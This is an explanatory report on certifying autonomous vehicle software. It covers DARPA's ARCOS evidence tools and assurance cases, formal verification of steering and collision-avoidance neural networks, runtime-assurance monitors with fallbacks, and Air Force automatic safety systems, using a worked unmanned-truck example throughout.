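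DesCert, a team from SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington, worked on generating evidence. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which engineers produce evidence while they develop new software, instead of collecting it afterwards. They analyse the requirements, break the high-level ones into more detailed ones and use formal tools at each stage. For the truck, an evaluator could trace the 50 km/h limit to the number 5,000, and then to the proof about the limiter's code.

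GE Aerospace and Galois built the program's evidence store, the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK). Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* explains that RACK collects data from requirements tools, code repositories and build systems into a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. A test result, for example, might be linked to the requirement it tests and the version of the code it ran on. RACK checks the data against an ontology, a set of rules about which items and links should exist. If every test result must be linked to a version of the code, RACK can flag one that isn't. Evaluators can also query RACK for requirements that have no successful test on the current version, instead of searching through documents.

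### An assurance case for a speed limit

Researchers from Honeywell, SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and the British firm Adelard worked on the assessment step in the CLARISSA project. *CLARISSA*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, contrasts the project's method with traditional aviation certification, in which developers show that they followed prescribed standards such as DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software. Developers know exactly what those standards demand, but regulators know less about a design than the people who made it. The standards also don't explain the reasons behind their rules, whereas an assurance case puts the reasons in writing.

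Here is a small one for the truck, with its original limit of 50 km/h.

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The truck never exceeds 50 km/h on the roads of its base | The argument below |
| Argument | The top claim follows if the three sub-claims and the side-claim are true | Reviewers' judgment |
| Sub-claim 1 | The limiter never sends a value above 5,000 | Machine-checked proof |
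| Sub-claim 2 | Every speed command goes through the limiter | Inspection of the wiring and settings |
| Sub-claim 3 | With values up to 5,000, the motor controller keeps the truck at or below 50 km/h | 200 runs on a flat test track |
| Side-claim | The base has no steep hills | Survey of the roads |

A reviewer then notices that the motor controller calculates the truck's speed by counting wheel turns. If mechanics fit tyres that are 10% larger, the truck travels 10% further with each turn and reaches 55 km/h when the controller registers 50. The proof is still valid and the test reports are accurate, but the top claim is false.

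CLARISSA's method treats this doubt as a possible "defeater" and gives it a small case of its own. If the repair manual allows the larger tyres, the defeater stands, and the engineers must either fix the problem, perhaps by changing the manual, or record it as a risk they accept. If they fix it, they keep the answered doubt in the file, so a later reviewer may not need to raise it again. Engineers can also keep updating a case after the system enters service.

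### How CLARISSA checks a case

Ordinary prose is hard for a computer to check, so CLARISSA's users restate each claim as an object, a property and an environment. Sub-claim 1 becomes "the limiter", "never sends a value above 5,000" and "on the truck's processor". Adelard's ASCE, a commercial program for writing assurance cases, converts the case into a logic program in which evidence becomes facts and arguments become rules. The reasoning engine s(CASP) then tests whether the top claim follows, whether any claims contradict each other and whether any recorded doubts are unresolved. Users can add their own rules, such as one requiring a report on how much of the code each set of tests exercised.

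CLARISSA also has reusable templates, which its developers call theories. The template for static analysis lists what such a tool can establish, the evidence the user must attach and the doubts the user should consider. Experts could approve a template once, and evaluators would then only have to check that each case uses it properly.

The researchers tried the tools on part of ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones. Another group in ARCOS had built and formally verified the safety-critical software for a surveillance drone that must stay inside a geofence. The CLARISSA team collected the evidence into a case with three branches, arguing that the requirements described what users wanted, that the software met those requirements, and that it had no other unacceptable effects. Varadarajan and colleagues say the US Federal Aviation Administration is increasingly recognising this structure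 as an alternative to the usual process, especially for software that uses machine learning.

Most of the doubts the team recorded concerned inadequate justifications or missing evidence, which is useful to know about software that researchers had already formally verified. But the tools' developers built the case themselves, and two of them had also worked on DesCert, so the trial doesn't show how well the tools would work for outside certifiers. The developers also report no comparison with a traditional review of the same evidence.

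The trial did not solve the problem of combining evaluations either. In October 2023 the team was still exploring how to check that templates used in the same case do not conflict.

### Why confidence is hard to combine

An assurance case often depends on many claims, none of them certain. Suppose a top claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and reviewers are 99% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

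0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90%. If one hidden fault would make all ten false together, and nothing else could make any of them false, the figure is 99%. If no two can be false at the same time, it is exactly 90%.

CLARISSA's preferred rule, the sum of doubts, adds up the doubt about each sub-claim and side-claim. Ten doubts of 1% make 10%, which leaves 90% confidence. This is the lowest figure consistent with the ten estimates, so the rule is safe to use when nobody knows how the claims depend on each other. It becomes less useful as a case grows. With 100 sub-claims at 99%, the rule leaves no confidence, while assuming the sub-claims are independent would give 37%. To keep 99% confidence in the top claim under this rule, reviewers would need to be 99.99% sure of each of the 100 sub-claims, and few people could defend a judgment that precise.

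No rule can correct wrong estimates. Suppose all ten sub-claims rest on tests that used the same speedometer, and there is a 5% chance that it misread badly enough to make all of them false. If the reviewers assumed it worked when they gave their 99% figures, confidence in the top claim should be about 86% (0.95 × 0.904), not 90%.

Confidence in a claim can also be high when the evidence for it is weak. CLARISSA therefore measures the weight of evidence separately. One of its measures compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

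log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

If 80% of faulty speed limiters would also pass the 1,000 tests between 0 and 200 km/h, the ratio inside the brackets is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tests provided no evidence. An engineer who was 95% sure beforehand that the limiter worked should be 96% sure afterwards, almost entirely because of her prior belief. If only 1% of faulty limiters would pass a wider range of tests, the ratio would be 100 and her confidence would rise to about 99.9%.

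### A complete case can still be wrong

If nobody had thought of the tyres, the truck's case could still have passed every automated check, because each claim would have evidence, the top claim would follow from the others, and every recorded doubt would be answered. A computer can confirm that people have answered the doubts they recorded, but they may have missed an important one. Reviewers might even be less suspicious of a tidy, machine-checked case than of a pile of documents.

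The CLARISSA paper does not claim that its software can certify anything. Its method requires people to attest that the remaining risks are negligible, that each step of reasoning is justified and that the evidence is strong enough. Searching for defeaters is expected to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for support, and the method includes libraries of known doubts. For instance, a template for track tests could ask whether the vehicle in service will differ from the one on the track, which might well have led someone to the tyres. The paper argues that automation frees reviewers from repetitive checks so that they can concentrate on such questions.

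This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but part of DARPA's original aim for ARCOS was to rely less on human evaluators, and the hardest judgments in a CLARISSA case still depend on them. The authors also planned to use language models to translate claims into the formal notation and to help assemble cases. That would make a persuasive case easier to write, whether or not its premises were true.

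### Are the tools in use, and do they save time?

Bishop told Judson's outlet in June 2024 that checking software evidence automatically was viable. He was less sure that the whole Defense Department could adopt it. Contractors would need an incentive to use the tools, certifying organisations would have to accept the results, and people without PhDs would have to be able to operate the tools. PROVERS is working on making proof tools usable by such people. Bishop also said that large technology companies were already taking up some of the tools, but Judson did not name any of the companies in the report.

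Vanderbilt University has since opened the ARCOS Tool Portal, where outsiders can get the program's tools, including RACK. ARCOS aims to make certification rapid, but neither DARPA's descriptions of the program nor the CLARISSA paper reports how many hours the tools saved an evaluator.

Newer Pentagon rules could create demand for such tools. The department's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Development teams must record the AI models and important datasets they used to generate or test software, and include that record in a package of evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. RACK stores and queries records of this kind. But the guidance treats code written by AI as unverified, and a person must review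 and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security.

A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 calls for a single process that would cut the time to authorise tested counter-drone systems to days or weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must use approvals that other parts of the department have already given. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Some details may have changed, because Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

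The memo deals with the repeated evaluations that DARPA complained about in 2019, but it covers only one kind of system and doesn't require any of ARCOS's tools. Officials still have to decide which changes are material, and a new set of tyres might not seem material to them.

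## What can be proved about a neural network that steers a vehicle?

If a small neural network steers using a few measured numbers, such as position and heading, engineers can prove that its steering commands stay within limits, and sometimes that the vehicle will stay on its path. If it steers using camera images, the main proof so far covers only the images that a mathematical model of the camera can produce. Several of the tools for such proofs came from research groups in Assured Autonomy, DARPA's 2017 program on continual assurance for systems with learned parts.

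### DARPA's plan for Assured Autonomy

When it announced the program that August, DARPA (2017) said it would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, to show that a driverless vehicle is safe enough by comparing its accident rate with that of human drivers. It added that simulation gives very little confidence about rare disasters. DARPA's slides for bidders cited a RAND Corporation estimate of 11 billion miles of driving, which would take 500 years and cost $6 billion.

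The agency wanted mathematical evidence to replace most of these trials. It divided the work of continual assurance into four technical areas:

- tools to design and verify a system with learned components before it enters service;
- monitors that watch the system in operation and enforce safety limits;
- assurance cases that a computer re-evaluates as conditions change;
- vehicles on which to try all of this, with a set of challenge problems.

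An organisation that supplied a vehicle could not also win a contract to build the tools. The plan called for three phases between 2018 and 2022. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the teams that made the most progress in the first phase.

| Vehicle | Evaluation team | Researchers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Taxi along the centre line and avoid obstacles |
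| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | An Army vehicle research centre | HRL | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seafloor without a map |

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Other contractors included SRI and Galois. SRI received $2.02 million, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan to train networks so that they would be provably correct, but it reports no results.

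DARPA's slides also gave targets "for illustration purposes". In 2017, engineers could verify systems with ten or more dimensions (quantities such as position, speed and heading), but only if no component was learned. By the last phase, DARPA hoped to verify systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components.

The agency's progress report is hard to compare with these targets because it says HRL's method for separating ground from obstacles in laser scans "is verified to satisfy mathematical correctness properties" without naming the properties. Most of what the teams demonstrated on the vehicles concerned monitoring during operation. The published mathematics shows more clearly what anyone could prove in advance.

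### A steering network with two neurons

Researchers try to prove two kinds of statement about such networks. The first is that no input in a given set produces a forbidden output. The second is that the vehicle stays out of unsafe states while the network steers it. Proving this requires analyzing the network and the vehicle together, because each steering command changes the vehicle's position, which changes the network's next input. Reachability analysis calculates every state the vehicle could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that none is unsafe.

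Suppose a tiny network keeps the small unmanned truck in its lane. Its only input, x, is the truck's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre. The truck starts with x somewhere between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons of a common type, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

The steering command u moves the truck sideways by u metres, so its offset changes from x to x + u. An engineer wants to prove that the truck never gets more than 1 metre from the centre.

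The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the next offset lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This result isn't useful because the truck could reach 1.5 only if it were at x = 1 and the network steered as if it were at x = −1. Interval arithmetic includes that case because it doesn't record that x and u are related.

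The engineer can do better by splitting the inputs at x = 0:

- If x is in [0, 1], then h₂ = 0 and u is in [−0.5, 0]. The next offset is in [−0.5, 1].
- If x is in [−1, 0], then h₁ = 0 and u is in [0, 0.5]. The next offset is in [−1, 0.5].

These two cases cover every starting point, and in both the truck stays within 1 metre. Because the truck ends each step in the range where it started, the same argument applies to every later step. Bell and LaPadula used the same kind of reasoning for secure computers in the 1970s.

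The engineer can get a stronger result by keeping the formula instead of the range. Whether x is positive or negative, u is exactly −0.5x, so the next offset is 0.5x. The largest possible offset therefore halves at every step, to 0.5 metres, then 0.25, then 0.125. This shows that the truck approaches the centre of its lane, in addition to staying in the lane as the split showed.

### How the tools avoid checking every case

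A verification tool may have to consider two cases for each ReLU, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Tools therefore try to rule out most combinations at once and consider a ReLU's two cases separately only where they have to.

Four early tools came at least partly from institutions on Assured Autonomy's teams, though this alone doesn't show that DARPA's money paid for them:

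- **Marabou**, from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, turns a question about a network into a set of constraints and searches for a counterexample, such as a starting point within 1 metre that leads to an offset beyond 1 metre. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) explains that Marabou combines optimisation with estimates of each neuron's range, and splits hard problems into parts that it can solve in parallel. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), researchers have also used it to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation.
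- **NNV**, from Vanderbilt, passes whole sets of inputs through the network one layer at a time. As *NNV* (2020) explains, it can calculate the exact set of outputs for some networks, or a slightly larger set that takes less work.
- **Verisig**, from the University of Pennsylvania, handles networks built from smooth S-shaped functions called sigmoids. A sigmoid σ satisfies the equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Ivanov and Weimer (2018), in *Verisig*, use this fact to rewrite the network as a system of differential equations. They then join it to the equations for the vehicle and analyse both with existing reachability tools.
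- **Sherlock**, from SRI and the University of Colorado, finds the range of a network's output. It alternates a quick search for a larger output with an exact solver, which either finds a larger one still or proves that none exists.

NNV's sets show how a tool can keep the relation that interval arithmetic loses. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all the points

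c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a central point, the v's are directions, and the inequalities limit the distance in each direction. For the right half of the truck's lane, the tool can represent the offset as x = α with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. The steering command is then −0.5α and the next offset is 0.5α. The tool gets the exact answer because the offset and the steering command depend on the same α.

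The most successful tools today use a different shortcut, in which they enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. For the truck, h₁ is always at least x, and h₂ is never more than (1 − x)/2 when x is between −1 and 1. Therefore

x + u ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.25x + 0.25 ≤ 0.5.

This gives the exact upper limit without any splitting. Using the weaker fact that h₁ is at least 0 would have given a limit of 1. Because the limit depends on the choice of lines, α,β-CROWN, a tool from the University of Illinois and several other universities, adjusts their slopes automatically and splits neurons only when the lines are too loose.

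### Collision warnings in under two minutes

The best-known test for these tools is a set of 45 networks based on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One of the test's ten properties is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

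When researchers first tried to verify these networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that in July 2026 three verification tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47.

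The 47 failures are as useful as the proofs, because each comes with a specific situation in which the network gives the wrong advice. But each proof covers only a single piece of advice. The proofs don't show that two aircraft that follow the advice for a minute will miss each other. Proving that would take a reachability analysis with a model of how both aircraft move.

### Taxiing by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analysed a complete loop of this kind, in which a network steers a Cessna 208B by camera down a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, which the system reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network uses this image to estimate p, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, its heading error in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering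 angle, in degrees, to −0.74p − 0.44θ. An aircraft 2 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it.

Even this tiny picture has 128 inputs. Dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would give 2¹²⁸ combinations to check, about 3 × 10³⁸. The specification is a worse problem, as it was for the truck's pedestrian detector. A proof about all possible pictures would fail because most of them look like static, and nobody can state in terms of pixels which ones show a runway.

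Researchers had mostly avoided this problem by proving only that a network withstands small changes to the pixels of a given picture. Katz and colleagues point out that such proofs don't cover larger changes a pilot would expect, such as different lighting or skid marks.

The researchers replaced the camera with a model of it. They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway. In this method, one network generates pictures, another learns to tell them from the originals, and the competition improves both. The generator's four inputs were p, θ and two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They then connected the generator to the steering network, which gave a combined network with four inputs instead of 128, so they could use a range of values for each input in place of "all pictures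 of this runway".

The rest of the proof resembles the truck example on a larger scale:

1. The researchers divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 ranges each, which gave 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause.
3. From these angles, the researchers calculated which cells the aircraft might be in one second later.
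4. They marked every cell beyond the edge of the runway as unsafe. They then marked any cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one, and repeated this until nothing changed.

Researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis couldn't rule out an exit when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The paper doesn't report how long the computation took.

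These guarantees hold only for pictures that the generator can produce, which are several steps away from what a real camera sees. The generator was trained to imitate pictures from a simulator. The verifier couldn't handle that generator, so the researchers trained a simpler one to imitate it. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after finding that extreme values often produced flawed pictures, which made the proof easier but reduced the set of pictures it covers.

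Katz and colleagues measured part of this gap. For every training picture, they calculated the closest picture that the generator could make. In the worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly different angle. This check compares the generator only with the simulator, on one stretch of runway. They left other weather and times of day for later work.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes its taxiing system as based on Boeing's TaxiNet. The proof tracked two quantities, the aircraft's offset and its heading, while DARPA had hoped for 100, according to its slides. NASA and the National Science Foundation paid for the research, although Stanford was also on Collins's team for Assured Autonomy.

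Later researchers have improved the calculation. The 2021 proof assumed that the controller acts exactly once a second, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* extends the analysis to the time between actions. The 2021 proof also combined the extreme positions in each cell with the extreme steering angles, as interval arithmetic did for the truck, so it included some movements that can't happen. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this error by analysing the camera model, the network and the aircraft's movement together, over one or two steps at a time. Each additional step adds two inputs and makes the problem harder. Neither improvement makes the generated pictures more realistic.

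### Pictures designed to deceive

A camera model describes ordinary pictures, but an enemy might put a printed pattern beside the runway to confuse the network. In 2019 DARPA started a separate program on such attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its goals were a theory of when a network can resist deception, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and better ways to test those defences.

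The most tangible results are the test tools. Armory runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM began before the program, is a library of known attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns that can fool object-detection software.

Researchers have found guarantees against some precisely defined attacks, such as a patch of known size, but not the general guarantee against deception that the program's name suggests. Suppose a classifier divides a picture into 32 overlapping strips, labels each strip separately, and gives the picture the most common label. If it labels 25 strips "truck" and 7 "car", a patch that touches at most 8 strips can at most change the count to 17 against 15. The picture is still labeled "truck", whatever is printed on the patch, but the guarantee doesn't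 hold if the patch is bigger.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The table shows four of the tests that Ladner and colleagues report, with the result of the best tool on each. A tool solves a question if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. Two of the time limits are averages.

| Test | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Time limit per question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
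| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | About 1.5 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| Camera model of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | About 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

The control systems come closest to the truck example. The question is whether a vehicle that starts in a region marked safe can ever leave it, and each network includes the equations for how the vehicle moves. The camera model has the same purpose as the one for the runway. The tools did better on camera models with up to 68 million parameters than on much smaller networks that classify photographs, which suggests that the number of inputs that can vary matters more than the size of the network. The comparison is a little unfair, because the photograph test's designers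 had removed the easiest questions.

These photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the property to be proved is robustness to small changes in the pixels. Engineers can train a network to make robustness easier to prove, but the network then makes more mistakes. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of about 3% in each pixel's brightness, sorted only 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly into ten categories. The leading tool could prove that the network's answer was both correct and robust for 35% of the test pictures.

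Newer designs are also difficult to verify. The vision transformers in the competition, which use the same basic design as large language models, had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers had to simplify them for verification, and the networks classified about 60% of pictures correctly.

For larger networks, NNV now offers a statistical alternative. It runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates a range that should contain the output for a new input with a stated probability. The method takes little more computation than running the network and doesn't depend on the network's design. But *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such guarantees offer little protection against an enemy, who would look for the rare input that the sample missed.

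The verifiers are part of the trusted computing base, and they can give wrong answers. In the competition's main track, one unfinished tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Vibecheck, in second place, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

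A correct verifier may also analyse a slightly different network from the one in the vehicle. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's computer rounds its results. Engineers also often round a network's parameters to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues have extended NNV to cover such rounding. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, letting every parameter in one layer vary by 0.2% of that layer's range, roughly the error from storing the parameters in 8 bits. NNV proved the answer safe for 69 of 100 pictures, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

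## What keeps a learning vehicle safe where no proof applies?

When engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can add a simpler system that takes over before the vehicle reaches a situation it can't recover from. This method, called runtime assurance, has saved the lives of F-16 pilots, although in the F-16 it guards against human error. The evidence that it works for learned controllers comes from simulations and a few demonstrations.

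### A monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual parts of a run time assurance system. A primary controller, which may be an unverified neural network, drives the vehicle. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the controller's commands. When a safety condition is about to fail, a switching rule hands control to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify.

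Suppose a neural network drives the small unmanned truck at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The backup controller applies the brakes, which take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the truck by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before an obstacle is nearer than 12 metres. At 11 metres the truck has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues likewise distinguish states that break no rule now from the smaller set from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe.

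In practice, 12 metres is too little. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the truck travels 1 metre between checks, so the limit must be 13 metres. The sensor might also report a distance up to 1 metre too long, which raises the limit to 14. If the engineer ignored this error and the truck began its 12-metre stop when the obstacle was really 11 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s (11 km/h). On a wet road where the brakes slow the truck at only 4 m/s², it needs 14.5 metres even with a perfect sensor and constant checking. But a larger margin makes the truck stop for obstacles that the network would have steered around.

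This calculation does not depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage, but they warn that engineers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller. For example, a truck with a bad network might avoid collisions only by stopping repeatedly.

The method also needs a safe fallback and a danger that the monitor can recognise. Braking is usually safe for a truck, though not on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A laser rangefinder can measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it. But if the truck must treat a pedestrian differently from a bush, the monitor has to tell them apart, which is the task engineers needed a neural network for.

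Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the surrounding architecture prevents this from affecting safety. This is true only for dangers that the monitors detect in time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on pictures taken in sunshine may give bad answers in fog. Engineers can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is and triggers the fallback if the score is too high. For example, the score could measure the difference between a new picture and the most similar one in the training data.

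Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold. An engineer takes 99 normal pictures that she did not use for training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to 5%, she uses the 95th score as the threshold. If the next picture comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which happens 5% of the time.

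This guarantee covers only false alarms on data like the calibration data, not missed dangers. A detector that scored pictures by their average brightness would also meet the 5% limit, but it would miss a pedestrian in a strange costume on a sunny day. Engineers can estimate how many dangers a detector misses only by testing it on dangerous inputs, and those tests may leave out the kind that matters.

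Even a 5% false alarm rate is too high for most vehicles. If the truck's camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. With 99 calibration samples, the lowest limit on the false alarm rate the engineer can guarantee is 1%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 samples. When the season changes, normal pictures may no longer resemble the calibration data, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

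Vanderbilt University's team in Assured Autonomy worked on detectors for unusual inputs. Vardhan's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* lists one based on a random cut forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual input tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

### What happened in the Assured Autonomy trials

The first phase of Assured Autonomy lasted 18 months and included trials on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. In 2020, DARPA published only a general account of the results, without the number of runs, failures or false alarms for any of the three.

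After simulator trials, the researchers put their tools on Boeing's small test aircraft. As it taxied, the monitor detected an obstacle, and the fallback steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

HRL's researchers first used mathematical tools to look for situations in which a learned system would fail, then confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour. Their tools included a monitor that measures how far a vehicle departs from the mathematical model used in the proofs, so it can warn when the proofs may no longer apply. DARPA reports that HRL's system performed significantly better than a baseline in the physical trial on the MRZR.

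The undersea vehicle completed its inspection in much less time and with less energy than before. It could also do in one mission what usually took several. These results measure efficiency and don't show that the vehicle became safer.

The trials show that some of the safeguards worked on real vehicles, but not how reliably. Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, said at the time that important work remained before anyone could use the technology outside trials.

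Collins Aerospace tested its own safeguards on Boeing's taxiing system by giving the learned component a simulated defect. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that several different monitors kept the aircraft safe. The design followed ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of complex software on drones. Cofer's team also checked the architecture with AGREE and built an assurance case with Resolute, tools also used on the HACMS aircraft. The team had proofs about how the parts fitted together, but its evidence about the defective network came from a demonstration.

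### A network that plans around other aircraft

Boeing later demonstrated a learned system in flight. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a network by trial and error to avoid another aircraft and return to its route. Training took about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying. The simulated aircraft turned more slowly and braked more weakly than a real Cessna 208 can, so that the real aircraft could follow any path the network planned.

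In more than 10,000 further simulations, the system succeeded 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider a 2% failure rate too high for the system to work without a safety layer. The failures occurred when the two aircraft started too close together. In most of them a conflict was probably inevitable, so a backup planner might not have prevented those either. In the simulations, the other aircraft never changed course and the system had its exact position.

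The network proposes a route rather than steering the aircraft directly, so software can check the route before the aircraft follows it. Each route has 20 points, covers the next 400 seconds, and takes the network less than 60 milliseconds to produce. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how this worked in a demonstration with two aircraft. The network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. A monitor predicted where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft would be, then selected a route.

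Cofer's slides include a trial with a deliberately defective network. They also report that the Marabou verifier found cases in which a Boeing network failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. A monitor that predicts the distance between the two aircraft could detect such a failure whatever its cause.

Boeing flew the learned system at Grant County International Airport in Washington State in 2021. The 98% figure comes from simulations, because Osipychev and colleagues planned to publish the flight data separately. Their paper does not report how many encounters the team flew.

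### Assurance cases that change in operation

DARPA's definition of continual assurance includes updates during operation. Researchers at SGT, a NASA contractor on the program, worked on assurance cases that could support such updates.

In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) studied a network that acts as a sensor for taxiing. They estimated its uncertainty with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method whose estimates usually become less certain as inputs move away from its data. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes how software can recalculate confidence in a safety property during operation, and applies the method to an aviation platform.

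Suppose the truck's assurance case claims that the truck will stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and the engineers have set a minimum confidence of 95% for this claim. In clear weather, the software might calculate 99% confidence. If fog reduces that to 90%, the truck hands control to its fallback.

Here only the confidence in one claim changes, not the argument around it. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* left real-time updates of the wider assurance case for future work. Recalculating the confidence also cannot add a danger that nobody thought of, such as the truck's larger tyres.

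### How the Air Force combines proof, tests and pilots

The Air Force has flown jets with two kinds of automatic safeguard, and has also let learned agents fly with a pilot on board.

| System | Who or what normally flies | Main evidence of safety | Left to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 | Pilot | Flight tests and rescues in service | All flying until the last moment; an override |
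| Safety filter on the X-62A, 2024 | Pilot | Proof about a simplified model; flight tests | Flying within the limits; ending a test |
| Learned agents on the X-62A, from 2022 | Learned agent | Reported test flights | Watching the agent and taking over if necessary |

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is runtime assurance with a human as the primary controller. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system waits until the last instant to start a recovery. It then rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

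Before the Air Force put Auto GCAS into service, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force later released video of the incident.

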